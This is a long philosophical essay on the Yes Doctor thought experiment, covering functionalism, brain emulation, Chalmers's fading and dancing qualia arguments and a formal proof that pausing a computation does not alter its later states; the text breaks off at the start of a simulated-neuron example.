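# The Yes Doctor thought experiment: could a digitally simulated brain be stopped and restarted without loss of consciousness?

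## Consciousness, computation and simulated brains

In the Yes Doctor thought experiment, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind, a doctor offers to replace a patient's brain with a digital device. The device would receive the same signals from the eyes, ears and skin, send the same signals to the muscles, and retain the patient's memories, habits and plans. The logician Bruno Marchal gave the name "yes doctor" to the assumption behind accepting the offer, that a digital replacement would, at some level of detail, leave the patient's experience unchanged.

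Technicians could also record the complete state of a digital device at one instant, switch it off for a year, and restart it from the record. The patient might stop halfway through a sentence and finish it a year later, with no sense of having waited.

Whether this should worry anyone depends on three questions. Is the device conscious? If it is, does the pause change its experience, for example by ending it or by affecting later experience? And does the same subject, meaning the one who has the experiences, begin and finish the sentence?

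These are easy to confuse. If a sound argument showed that silicon chips cannot feel anything, the year's pause would be harmless because there would be no experience to interrupt. The argument would not support the idea that stopping a *conscious* machine damages its experience. A critic could also grant that the device is conscious and that the sentence comes out whole, but still hold that the patient died when the power went off and that a successor with the same memories finished it.

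### Consciousness and three kinds of functionalism

Consciousness here means subjective experience. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense and gives as examples the feeling of a scraped knee, the sight of a color and the taste of chocolate. Consciousness is different from intelligence. Even if the doctor's device passed every test of memory and intelligence, it would still be an open question whether it felt anything.

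People who think a simulated brain would feel something are usually functionalists, but some versions of functionalism give the patient no reason to expect this. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes three versions in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*.

According to bare functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is whatever tends to be caused by tissue damage and tends to cause writhing, groaning, avoidance and calls to the doctor. It could be a pattern of firing neurons in one creature and something quite different in a Martian. So two systems that respond alike to the same stimuli, through the same kinds of internal change, have the same mental life, whatever they are made of. The internal changes matter as well as the behavior. A giant lookup table with a stored reply for every possible stimulus might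 behave like a person, but Schwitzgebel thinks it is probably too different inside to count. Functionalists tend to leave vague how similar the insides must be, but a doctor building the device would have to decide.

Computational functionalism is the stronger claim that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the machine is made of. Bare functionalists can reject this on two grounds. The first starts from an observation by the philosopher John Searle, a critic of computational theories of mind, that a computer model of a hurricane doesn't get anyone wet and a model oven doesn't cook a turkey. Bare functionalists can agree, and insist that a state with no tendency to produce actual screaming and avoidance is not pain, just as a substance with no tendency to sicken anyone is not poison. Computational functionalists hold that the abstract pattern is enough and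 that the physical nature of the inputs and outputs is irrelevant. The doctor's device, wired into a living body, would meet both standards. If the doctor moved the same program to a server and gave it only a simulated body, the two sides would disagree about whether anyone was still in pain.

The other ground is that not every causal relation is a computation. Schwitzgebel uses an account from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, on which a computation manipulates variables by rules that depend only on which values the variables can take, such as 0 or 1, and not on their physical makeup. A voltage or the position of a wooden peg can serve as such a variable. If some causal relations in a brain are not computations in this sense, a bare functionalist may still hold that the mind depends on them.

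Digital computational functionalism also holds that the computation that matters is digital, meaning that it proceeds in separate steps between distinct states. Campero and colleagues point out that a computational functionalist could deny that ordinary digital hardware can be conscious, on the grounds that the brain computes with continuously varying quantities and consciousness requires this. They note that someone could also reject computational functionalism and still accept a conscious digital machine, provided its hardware meets some further condition. The usual argument for saying yes to the doctor depends on the digital version of the view, because functionalism alone is not enough to support that answer.

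### States, algorithms and implementation

The *state* of a computation is everything about it at one step that, together with its inputs, fixes what it does next. A subway turnstile has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin takes it from locked to unlocked, and a push takes it back again. To predict what it will do when somebody pushes, one needs its present state and nothing else about its past. In symbols, if s(t) is the state at step t and i(t) is the input, then

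s(t+1) = F(s(t), i(t)),

where F is the rule of the machine. The letter t counts steps. It does not count seconds, and the rule is the same whether a step follows the last one after a nanosecond or after a year.

Two machines can compute the same function, giving the same output for every input, while passing through quite different states. Campero and colleagues use the example of sorting a list. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list into pieces, sorts them and merges the results. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. Because different algorithms can compute the same function, computational functionalism can be read in two ways. On the first reading, which Campero and colleagues associate with Alan Turing, only the functions a system can compute matter. On the second, which they associate with David Chalmers and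 Piccinini among others, how the system computes them matters too. The lookup table that behaves like a person meets the first standard but not the second. Most of the debate about digital brains relies on something like the second reading.

*Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. Hilary Putnam and Searle argued that which computation a system implements depends only on how an observer chooses to describe it. In *Computation, Church-Turing, and all that jazz*, Massimo Pigliucci (2013) recounts a case due to Ian Hinckfuss and William Lycan, in which a bucket of water contains so many microscopic processes that some of them might, for a while, match the steps of a human program. If such a match were enough, computational functionalists would have to accept that buckets of water can have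 experiences. The question about pausing would also lose its point, since some puddle would probably be running the patient's program while the device was off.

The usual response is to require more than a matching series of states. Chalmers and Piccinini, in different ways, require the right causal organization. On a counterfactual version of this requirement, a system implements a computation only if it would also have followed the rule had its inputs or states been different. A turnstile meets this requirement because it would have stayed locked without the coin. The water in the bucket does not, because someone picked out its states after the fact to fit one particular run, and nothing about the water guarantees that a different input would have led to the state the program prescribes. Pigliucci calls the bare matching account by far the weakest available, which seems right, though the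 stronger accounts have their own difficulties.

### Simulation and emulation

Writers on the thought experiment often use the term "simulated brain" loosely. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, following a stricter usage that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom introduced in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but does not necessarily reproduce its internal processes. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

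Their illustration is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, its answer will most likely be made up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none.

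The doctor must supply an exact emulation, one that at the chosen level passes from state to state just as the original would have with the same inputs. Real emulations would be imperfect, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, to be measured separately. The thought experiment stipulates that the copy is good enough, but this covers only its dynamics. No definition can settle the first of the patient's three questions, which is whether an exact emulation feels anything.

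### The Church-Turing thesis and its limits

Defenders of computational theories of mind sometimes appeal to the Church-Turing thesis, which dates from the 1930s, as if it had settled the matter. The thesis concerns effective methods, which are procedures made up of finitely many exact instructions that a clerk could follow with pencil and paper and without any ingenuity. Turing described a simple imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives a common formulation of the thesis, that every effective computation can be carried out by a Turing machine. Alonzo Church had already defined computability differently, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine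 can do the work of any other Turing machine, given a description of it, which is why one computer can run many different programs.

The Church-Turing thesis is about the limits of what a rule-following clerk can calculate, and a brain might or might not stay within those limits. Pigliucci, drawing on the philosopher Jack Copeland, lists eminent philosophers who have missed this distinction. Paul and Patricia Churchland, for instance, wrote that Turing's results entail that a standard digital computer, with enough memory and time, can compute any rule-governed function from inputs to outputs. Turing's results don't entail this, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s of precisely defined functions that no Turing machine computes, such as the one that sorts all programs into those that eventually halt and those that run forever. Copeland calls the inference from "the brain is a mechanism"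 to "a Turing machine can simulate the brain" the Church-Turing fallacy. Piccinini, in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, finds what may be the earliest example in the work of John von Neumann.

Physics and physiology provide better reasons for thinking that a computer could reproduce what a brain does. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that one could simulate neurons mechanically if one knew their electrical properties, the full shape of their branches, the strengths of their synapses and the concentrations of their many ion channels. A reader who replied to Pigliucci's post made the more general point that nobody has found a law of physics that a computer cannot approximate as closely as one likes. Copeland regards the question as open, and strictly it is, but a patient who refused the device because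 brains might exploit uncomputable physics would be relying on a possibility for which there is at present no good evidence.

Even if a computer can calculate everything a brain will do, the Church-Turing thesis does not show that the brain is a computer or that running the calculation produces experience. A computer can also calculate the path of a planet, but that does not make the planet a computer. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, accepts that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain and says that this follows trivially from Church's thesis. It follows only if those operations can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, a point Copeland emphasizes. Searle nevertheless denies that running a program is enough for a mind, because a person could work through the steps of a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of it. Most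 functionalists reject this argument, but the Church-Turing thesis does not help them refute it.

### How far brain simulation has got

No doctor can yet offer a patient a digitally simulated brain. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, describes the largest complete wiring map of a brain, that of a fruit fly with 166,700 neurons. Mineault warns that the popular demonstrations built on this map, in which a virtual fly plays video games, are not uploaded flies, because the map omits much, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse. The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail is about a cubic millimeter, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate is 0.00007% of the whole.

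Size is no longer the main obstacle. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the scale of a human brain, on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. But the neurons are highly simplified, the wiring between regions comes from MRI scans, the program draws the synapse strengths at random, and the network cannot learn. It does not copy any particular person's brain. Stanford University's planned "digital twin" of the human brain will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That makes it closer to the diary than to the doctor's device. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that a true human emulation is likely a few decades away.

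## The Yes Doctor hypothesis and the case for it

Nobody can build the device yet, so a patient deciding in advance has only arguments to go on. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, Bruno Marchal (2004) adopts the Yes Doctor hypothesis as a working assumption to see what follows, and states that he is arguing neither for nor against the idea that we are machines. In his intellectual memoir, *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) repeats that he will not defend the hypothesis and keeps his own opinion of it private. The case for saying yes comes from other philosophers, above all David Chalmers.

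### Marchal's three assumptions

Marchal calls his full assumption "comp", short for computationalism. It has three parts:

1. *The yes doctor hypothesis.* There is some level of description of my parts at which a "functionally correct digital substitution" for them would cause no change in experience that I was aware of.
2. *The Church thesis.* All universal digital machines can compute the same functions on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Marchal takes this to imply that any of them can emulate any other exactly, if one ignores how long the work takes.
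3. *Arithmetical realism.* Statements of arithmetic, such as "1 + 1 = 2" or the statement that a certain program will eventually stop, are true or false whatever anyone thinks, and do not depend on there being a physical universe.

The patient's decision depends mainly on the yes doctor hypothesis. The Church thesis makes the choice of computer unimportant. The doctor's offer does not depend on arithmetical realism, so a patient who thinks that people invented numbers can still accept it. Marchal needs arithmetical realism for his own argument that, if comp is true, the physical world is not fundamental and the laws of physics must follow from facts about computations. He allows that a convinced materialist may treat this result as a reason to reject comp.

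As Marchal words it, the yes doctor hypothesis requires only that the person not be *aware* of a change in experience. Taken literally, this would allow a device that felt nothing, since someone with no experience is not aware of losing it. Marchal clearly means that experience continues as before. In his memoir he restates the hypothesis as "the Mechanist Bet", that there is a level at which I *survive* the replacement. This version rules out a device that feels nothing, but it also assumes that the same subject wakes up after the operation, which is a separate question.

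### The substitution level

Marchal calls the level of detail at which the replacement works the *substitution level*, and he illustrates it with books. If a printer replaces chapter 4 of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time* with chapter 4 of *Alice in Wonderland*, the result is a different book. If the printer replaces every letter with a fresh copy of the same letter, the book stays the same. Marchal uses the example to answer people who say that they could survive a heart transplant, but that after a brain transplant the donor would be the survivor. He agrees, because exchanging whole brains is like exchanging whole chapters. The doctor has to replace the brain in much smaller parts, as the printer does with letters.

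The hypothesis leaves open what the letters are. They might be neurons, synapses or single molecules. Only a copy that is too coarse would fail, so a doctor who is unsure can copy more detail than necessary. Marchal requires only a scan at or below the substitution level.

Marchal also holds that nobody can know the correct level. His reason comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a consistent reasoning machine can prove. Write B*p* for "the machine believes *p*" and *f* for a contradiction. For any machine that can do enough arithmetic and reasons correctly about itself, Gödel's second theorem gives

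¬B*f* → ¬B(¬B*f*).

In words, if the machine never believes a contradiction, it also never comes to believe that it never will believe one. According to Marchal, logicians agree that incompleteness can also be used to show that if we are consistent machines, we cannot know which machines we are. If so, a patient could not know for certain that a given substitution level was the right one, because a complete scan at that level would then tell them which machine they were.

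This limit is narrower than it sounds, because "know" here means something close to "prove", and the knower is an idealized reasoner whose beliefs never conflict. Nobody can prove in that sense that an anesthetic is safe, either. Despite Gödel's theorem, neuroscientists can gather evidence about which details of a brain affect what it does, and can discover that a proposed level leaves something out.

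Still, the patient cannot be certain, so Marchal calls saying yes an "act of faith" and, in the memoir, a bet. In lectures, he leads up to the bet gradually. He drops a pencil on the desk and asks the audience whether they have survived. When they say yes, he asks whether they would survive an artificial heart transplant, and continues in this way until he reaches an artificial brain. A computationalist, by his definition, answers yes every time. He points out that the question is becoming practical, since electronic implants already give some blind people "a sort of vision". Most of such a person's brain is still living tissue, however, so these cases provide little evidence about whether someone would survive with an artificial brain.

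Marchal also sets few limits on what the doctor may have to replace. The "parts" in his definition are the parts of whatever I consider myself to be. They could include my body, my surroundings or even the universe, provided a computer could simulate them perfectly. At one point he lets the "generalised brain" be the whole Milky Way. He doubts that the brain is a quantum computer, but he allows for the possibility because an ordinary computer can compute whatever a quantum computer can.

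This makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If someone shows that experience depends on the gut or the room, a defender can include the gut or the room in the replacement. But it also makes the hypothesis less useful to the patient. If the correct replacement had to cover a galaxy, the hypothesis could be true and a device that fits inside a skull could still fail. For most of his thought experiments, Marchal therefore adds a separate assumption that what matters is the brain in the skull. He later drops this assumption, but the doctor's offer depends on it.

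### An argument for saying yes

An argument for the offer can be set out as follows:

1. At some level of detail, a computer can carry out everything the patient's brain does in turning inputs into behavior.
2. A device that correctly carries out that computation, starting from the patient's present state, will behave and report as the patient would have.
3. A device that preserves the organization of the brain at that level also preserves its experience.
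4. So a correct digital replacement would preserve the patient's experience.

Copeland leaves open Premise 1, the claim about physics and physiology, but the available evidence favors it. If it is true, Premise 2 follows almost by definition. The rule *F* fixes each next state, and a second rule *G* gives the output at each step, o(t) = G(s(t)). If the device begins in the same state as the brain and follows the same rules, its first output is the same. The body therefore makes the same movement, and in the same surroundings the next input is also the same. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the device always does what the brain would have done. If chance plays a part in the brain, *F* gives probabilities, and the device matches the range of things the patient might have said instead of the exact words.

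Neither premise mentions experience, so a critic who is certain that the device would feel nothing can accept both. The conclusion that it would have experiences therefore depends on premise 3. That premise is easy to miss because "it talks and acts just like the patient" seems to imply "it feels like the patient". Premise 3 also requires more than matching behavior, so it does not apply to the giant lookup table.

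Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a precise version of premise 3 that he calls the *principle of organizational invariance*. A description of a system's functional organization lists its components, the possible states of each, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs, but not what the components are made of. According to the principle, any two systems with the same organization, described in enough detail to determine everything they are disposed to do, have exactly the same kind of experience. The two must also be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise a person's sleeping twin would count as sharing their organization. Chalmers calls systems that meet these conditions *functional isomorphs*.

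If he is right, the substitution level is less mysterious than Marchal suggests. A copy detailed enough to reproduce all of the patient's behavioral dispositions would also be detailed enough for experience, and researchers can investigate behavior. They could never test every disposition, so the doctor would still be making a bet, though one based on evidence.

Chalmers presents the principle as a law of nature, not a truth of logic. He grants that a silicon duplicate that feels nothing is conceivable, but claims that none could exist in the actual world. Intuitions about strange cases do not settle the question. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to work like a brain, and found it absurd that the whole should have experiences. Chalmers replies that it seems just as absurd that 10^11 neurons should give rise to experience, yet they do. He thinks a different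 kind of thought experiment can break the deadlock.

### Replacing one neuron at a time

Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, used an early version of this experiment against Searle's view that a mind depends on the particular causal powers of brain tissue. He imagined computer chips gradually replacing the cells of your brain, each producing the same outputs for the same inputs as the cell it replaced. Pylyshyn wrote that if Searle was right, you would "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now" but eventually stop meaning anything by it, a view Pylyshyn found astonishing.

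Searle compared the mind's dependence on brain tissue to lactation, which also requires the right biological equipment. Pylyshyn objected that milk is a substance defined by its chemistry, whereas nobody supposes the brain secretes meaning. He was writing about meaning, but we can also ask whether experience is like a substance the brain secretes.

In Chalmers's more detailed version, the surgeon first replaces a single neuron with a chip. Tiny transducers convert the arriving electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes the neuron's response, and other devices convert the result back. Next the surgeon replaces a neighboring neuron. The two chips can communicate directly, so the surgeon removes the converters between them. The silicon region grows in this way until no neurons are left. Chalmers calls the final system Robot. Robot and every system in between have the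 same organization as the original person.

The surgeon might not be able to do this. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, discusses an objection from the philosopher Rosa Cao. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of ion channels, which respond to different chemicals in different ways. The lengths of its branches affect the timing of its signals. Nitric oxide passes straight through the membrane and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood chemistry and the supporting glial cells also influence the neuron's behavior, and some changes build up for a long time before they affect its firing. Schwitzgebel concludes that probably only another living neuron could do everything a living neuron does.

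This objection does not apply in the same way to a doctor who replaces the whole brain at once. A chip among living neurons has to release real nitric oxide because the neurons around it respond to the gas. A complete emulation only has to calculate how the gas would affect the other neurons, which are also simulated. It still needs working connections to the nerves and the bloodstream, but at far fewer places.

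The objection is more serious for the gradual series as an argument. Chalmers wants to show that if Robot felt nothing, some half-silicon person would be in an incredible condition. If the laws of nature rule out half-silicon people, that case never arises. He answers that gradual replacement must surely be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary for organization to fix experience only in those systems. This appeal to simplicity is reasonable, but weaker than an argument about an operation someone could actually undergo.

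### Fading qualia

Philosophers use the word *qualia* for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Suppose Robot has none. Suppose also that the person at the start of the series is at a basketball game with a headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Somewhere along the series, then, this rich experience disappears.

Consciousness might disappear all at once. In that case, replacing a single neuron would wipe out a whole field of experience, and a surgeon could switch it on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely because it would require a sudden jump in the laws of nature, unlike anything else we know of. Some physical systems respond very strongly to small changes, but he argues that their response is still continuous, so there are intermediate cases.

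The other possibility is that experience fades. Chalmers calls a person halfway through the series Joe. Joe sees pale pink where the original person saw bright red, hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels the headache as a slight twinge. But he has the same organization as the original person, so he still exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about his head. If states that play the role of judgments in his thinking count as judgments, he also judges that he sees bright red. He is rational, attentive and conscious, but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.

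Chalmers finds this hard to believe. When experience fades in ordinary life, for example as we fall asleep, our functioning changes too, and a drowsy person does not usually insist on being wide awake. He concludes that experience most likely does not fade in Joe or disappear in Robot.

In Searle's version of the halfway stage, the patient is going blind and knows it. When the doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that everything is dark, but hears their own voice calmly report seeing something red. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, when they supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle would not say that the chips are thinking it. For the patient to have the thought anyway, beliefs would have to be independent of everything happening in the brain.

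Some real people are badly wrong about their own experience, such as patients with damage to the visual part of the brain who insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not, so they show at most that *irrational* subjects can be this mistaken. He also denies that his argument works like the old one that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. He allows that there may be a continuum of cases between the person and Robot, but claims that the middle cases would be implausible for a separate reason, which is that Joe would be massively wrong about his own experience.

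If the argument works for silicon, it also works for stranger materials. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another, then gradually combining their jobs until one person does all the work and keeps written records of every component's state. He accepts that this system would also have the same experiences as the original brain, though the person doing the work would not have them. Some readers will see this as a reason to question the premises.

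### Dancing qualia

The fading argument shows at most that Robot would feel *something*. Robot might see blue where the original person sees red. The systems in between might then see intermediate colors, just as vivid and just as distinct from one another, and none of them would have to be wildly mistaken about their own experience. The case for Marchal's hypothesis must rule this out too, since the hypothesis excludes any noticeable change in the patient's experience.

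Chalmers therefore divides the series at the points where the surgeon has replaced 10 percent of the brain, 20 percent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue, so at least two neighboring systems must differ enough for one person to notice the difference if they had both experiences. Chalmers then imagines adding to the first system, as a backup to some of its neurons, a copy of the silicon circuit that replaces them in the second. A switch gives control to either the neurons or the circuit. The person sees a red apple when the neurons are in control and a blue one when the circuit is.

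Flipping the switch back and forth would repeatedly change the color the person experiences, but they would not notice. Both circuits affect the rest of the brain in exactly the same way, so the person would not react or even pause. Chalmers finds it wildly implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a change. If it were possible, he adds, it might be happening to all of us now, because the molecules in our brains change constantly while our organization stays the same.

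The argument rules out only differences that someone would notice, though this limit hardly matters for the patient. If ten unnoticeable steps could cover the whole difference between the person and Robot, there would be no dancing qualia and no absurdity.

A more serious objection concerns introspection, our ability to observe our own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, points out that if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signal before and after the switch, it is not at all absurd for introspection to miss a real difference. Chalmers agrees that unnoticed dancing is logically possible, and claims only that it is very implausible. But the experiment is designed to remove every way the person could have noticed. Our confidence that we would notice a red apple turning blue comes from ordinary cases, in which a change of color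 also changes what the rest of the brain receives.

### A reply from vague boundaries

According to Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Chalmers once considered the dancing argument the stronger of the two but now prefers the fading argument. Mogensen tries to show that someone can deny that Robot is conscious without concluding that Joe is systematically mistaken.

He starts from a biological view of consciousness, on which an experience *is* a certain pattern of activity in brain tissue, much as water is H₂O rather than any clear, drinkable liquid. The pattern extends across much of the brain and unifies the activity of distant groups of neurons. When chips replace neurons one at a time, the pattern stays the same because the chips pass on the same signals. But it becomes unclear whether it is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because the word "brain" has no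 sharp boundary and nobody can say exactly how much of a brain must be living tissue.

Let *E* be the rich experience of the basketball game. Early in the series the person definitely has *E*, and at the end Robot definitely has no experience. Mogensen proposes that in the middle it is indeterminate whether Joe has *E*, but definite that he has no *other* experience, such as a faded version of the game. Insofar as Joe is conscious, he therefore sees the bright red that he reports, and he is never a conscious person who mistakes pale pink for bright red.

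Experience does not disappear at any particular neuron either. Number the systems in the series X₁, X₂ and so on, and suppose that borderline statements are neither true nor false. Then for no number *i* is it true that

X*ᵢ* has *E* and X*ᵢ*₊₁ does not.

If truth comes in degrees, the statement "X*ᵢ* has *E*" becomes a little less true with every replacement.

Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can never find. If so, there is a last system with *E*, and one more chip destroys a rich experience all at once. Mogensen thinks even this need not be absurd, and gives an analogy in which someone writes the sentence "Kim is wearing brightly coloured yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The last legible sentence describes the socks as just as bright as the first one did, and after it there is no sentence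 at all. A conscious experience might likewise keep its full content while the brain activity that carries it degrades, and then vanish.

This reply is hard to accept, as becomes clear if the surgeon replaces the visual neurons first. We would expect the person to lose sight, if anything, and keep hearing the crowd. But then they would be blind without noticing, and Chalmers's argument would work again. To avoid this, Mogensen has to say that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. The untouched neurons for hearing then produce an experience of sound only as long as the overall pattern counts as brain activity. If that is indeterminate, it is also indeterminate whether the person hears anything. If the pattern no longer counts as brain activity, the person hears nothing, even though the neurons for hearing are working normally.

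This holism has some appeal because it would explain why the experiences a person has at one time seem united, and Chalmers himself accepts a version of it. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme has a rival theory that would count against holism, on which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for seeing. But as Mogensen notes, Lamme's theory would also weaken Chalmers's argument. Such activity need not involve the areas we use to report our experience, so a healthy person's introspection could fail to match their experience.

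Mogensen is confident that consciousness has vague boundaries but goes "back and forth" on the holism. He writes that he has certainly not refuted the fading qualia argument, and claims only that we should be less confident in its conclusion. That seems fair. He shows that someone who already holds a biological view, under which the finished device would definitely feel nothing, can keep it without accepting Joe's massive error. But he gives the patient no reason to adopt that view. He also doesn't help someone who thinks a silicon brain would have different experiences, rather than none, to answer the dancing qualia argument.

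Mogensen also reports an objection from Block that doesn't depend on holism. Chalmers relies on the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe's reasoning, which he infers from Joe's having the same organization as a healthy person. But if Joe's experience really has faded, his introspection is failing completely, which could well count as a malfunction. Insisting that the same organization rules out any malfunction assumes much of what Chalmers set out to prove. Mogensen suspects the argument could be repaired, since Joe's condition would be bizarre whether or not we call it a malfunction.

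### What the patient's report can show

Suppose the operation goes ahead. Afterwards, the patient says "I am fine", remembers the morning and says that the hospital coffee tastes bad. This seems like good evidence that the hypothesis was true.

But if the device is a correct copy, premise 2 guarantees these words whether or not anyone is feeling anything. Let *R* be the patient's report and *E* the claim that experience has survived. Then P(*R* | *E*) and P(*R* | not-*E*) are both 1, and by Bayes's theorem

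P(*E* | *R*) = P(*E*) / (P(*E*) + P(not-*E*)) = P(*E*).

The doctor should be exactly as confident after the conversation as before it, because the processes leading up to the report will produce the same report whether or not consciousness was lost. This may be just the kind of case where we should expect introspective reports to fail. Schwitzgebel makes this objection to the neuron replacement argument in general.

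Chalmers comes close to conceding the point when he considers trying the dancing experiment on himself. He writes that there would be no reason to do it because "we know what the result will be". He would report a constant shade of red. Yet he thinks this report would be hard-to-dispute evidence. It is hard to see why it would be, if the design of the switch lets us predict the result with certainty and both sides predict the same one.

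The conversation is still useful because, in practice, the doctor will not know whether the device is a correct copy. A badly made one might slur its words, forget names or complain that everything looks gray, so a normal conversation is evidence that the copy is correct. If the doctor thinks a correct copy is more likely to be conscious than a faulty one, this evidence can also raise the doctor's confidence that the patient is conscious. But that inference depends on premise 3, which the conversation does not test.

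The patient can hardly settle the matter for everyone else either. A patient whose experience has survived may feel that no further proof is necessary, but a device that felt nothing would express the same conviction and give the same reasons. Marchal reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He holds that no such experiment could prove comp, and that anyone who survives one has no way to communicate the proof to others.

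A functionalist can reply that we cannot observe other people's experiences either, yet we still take them at their word. The critic will answer that we have further evidence in their case, because their brains have the same origin and materials as ours, while the device shares only the organization. This is a disagreement about premise 3, which concerns whether organization is the similarity that matters.

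A better reply starts from what causes the reports. When a person with a living brain says "my head aches", a chain of events in the brain produces the words. If the ache plays no part in that chain, it is hard to see why living people's reports are evidence of anything they feel. If the ache does play a part, then a device that reproduces the chain step by step must contain something that has the same effects at the same point. A critic can say that the device contains a painless substitute. A functionalist will ask what the substitute lacks, given that it has the same causes as pain and the same effects on attention, memory, mood and speech. Under functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so the substitute lacks nothing. This argument will not persuade someone who rejects functionalism, but the critic still has to explain what pain adds.

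The functionalist can also point out that Chalmers bases his case on Joe, who is still conscious on the critic's own view, and not on what Robot says at the end. Chalmers asks whether a conscious, rational person could be so wrong. This is the argument's best feature, but the argument still depends on trusting the introspection of a person whose brain is half silicon as we trust that of people with ordinary brains. Someone who distrusts Robot's reports because of the chips can distrust Joe's for the same reason, but must then accept that Joe is as badly mistaken as Chalmers describes.

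Schwitzgebel, who rejects the neuron replacement argument, offers a more modest reason to think that consciousness does not require human biology. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, and we would be suspiciously lucky if Earth were the only place with conscious beings. Beings elsewhere are unlikely to share the fine details of our neurons. If some of them talk, cooperate and plan as we do, it is plausible that they are conscious, and so that consciousness does not depend on those details. He notes that this does not show silicon chips would be enough, because evolution may always produce some feature of living things that chips lack. He also thinks an outside observer could reasonably be more suspicious of a machine that people had designed to imitate conscious beings. The doctor's device invites some of that suspicion, since its makers want it to answer as the patient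 would. But they achieve this by copying the processes that produced the patient's answers, whereas a machine that only imitated the patient's conversation would not need to copy them.

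## How a computation is stopped and restarted

Technicians could stop the doctor's device and restart it whether or not it felt anything, and the method is older than electronic computers. In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who calculated with pencil and paper. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) observed that such a person can break off, forget the work and come back to it later, as long as they leave "a note of instructions" for continuing. He then imagined a computer who does only one step at a sitting, so each note has to contain enough to carry out one step and write the next note. Turing concluded that the note and the symbols on the tape completely determine how far the computation has got. He combined them into a single string called the "state formula", and each state formula determines the next.

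Turing introduced the note to replace the human computer's "state of mind" with something "more physical and definite." He made no claim about what the person feels. The note and the tape together are a saved state in the modern sense, since anyone who has them and knows the rules can continue the work.

### Why the length of the pause drops out

As before, a computation with state s(t) and input i(t) follows the rule

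s(t+1) = F(s(t), i(t)),

and its output is o(t) = G(s(t)). Suppose technicians save the complete state at step k, stop the device, and later restore what they saved. Suppose also that the device then receives the same inputs, in the same order, as it would have received without the pause. Write s′(t) for the states of the interrupted run. Then s′(t) = s(t) at every step from k onward.

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at one step and that, if it holds at any step, it also holds at the next. At step k the two states are equal because the technicians restored the state exactly. If they are equal at some step t, then

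s′(t+1) = F(s′(t), i(t)) = F(s(t), i(t)) = s(t+1),

so they are equal at step t+1 too. The claim therefore holds at k+1, k+2 and so on for as long as the device runs. Equal states give equal outputs, so every word and movement is also the same.

This proof holds for a pause of any length, because neither F nor G depends on the time at which the machine reaches a step. If each step takes δ seconds and the pause lasts D seconds, the machine reaches a later step t at time tδ without the pause and at time tδ + D with it. The number of pauses makes no difference either, and Turing's computer, for example, stops after every step and still gets the same answer.

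Some programs read the machine's clock. The clock reading is then an input, and it will be different after a year's pause, so the proof no longer applies. If the device uses a source of true randomness, such as electrical noise, the interrupted run may differ from the uninterrupted one, but only as two uninterrupted runs from the same state might differ from each other.

The same proof works for any series of inputs, including ones that never occur. This matters for the patient because the hospital room will have changed after a year. A patient who was stopped halfway through a sentence might see a stranger where the doctor had been standing and never finish the sentence. The proof guarantees only that the patient will react as they would have if the stranger had suddenly appeared while they were speaking.

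### A neuron that stops after two steps

A very simple simulated neuron has a single number, its voltage v, as its whole state. It follows the rule

v(t+1) = 0.9 v(t) + i(t),

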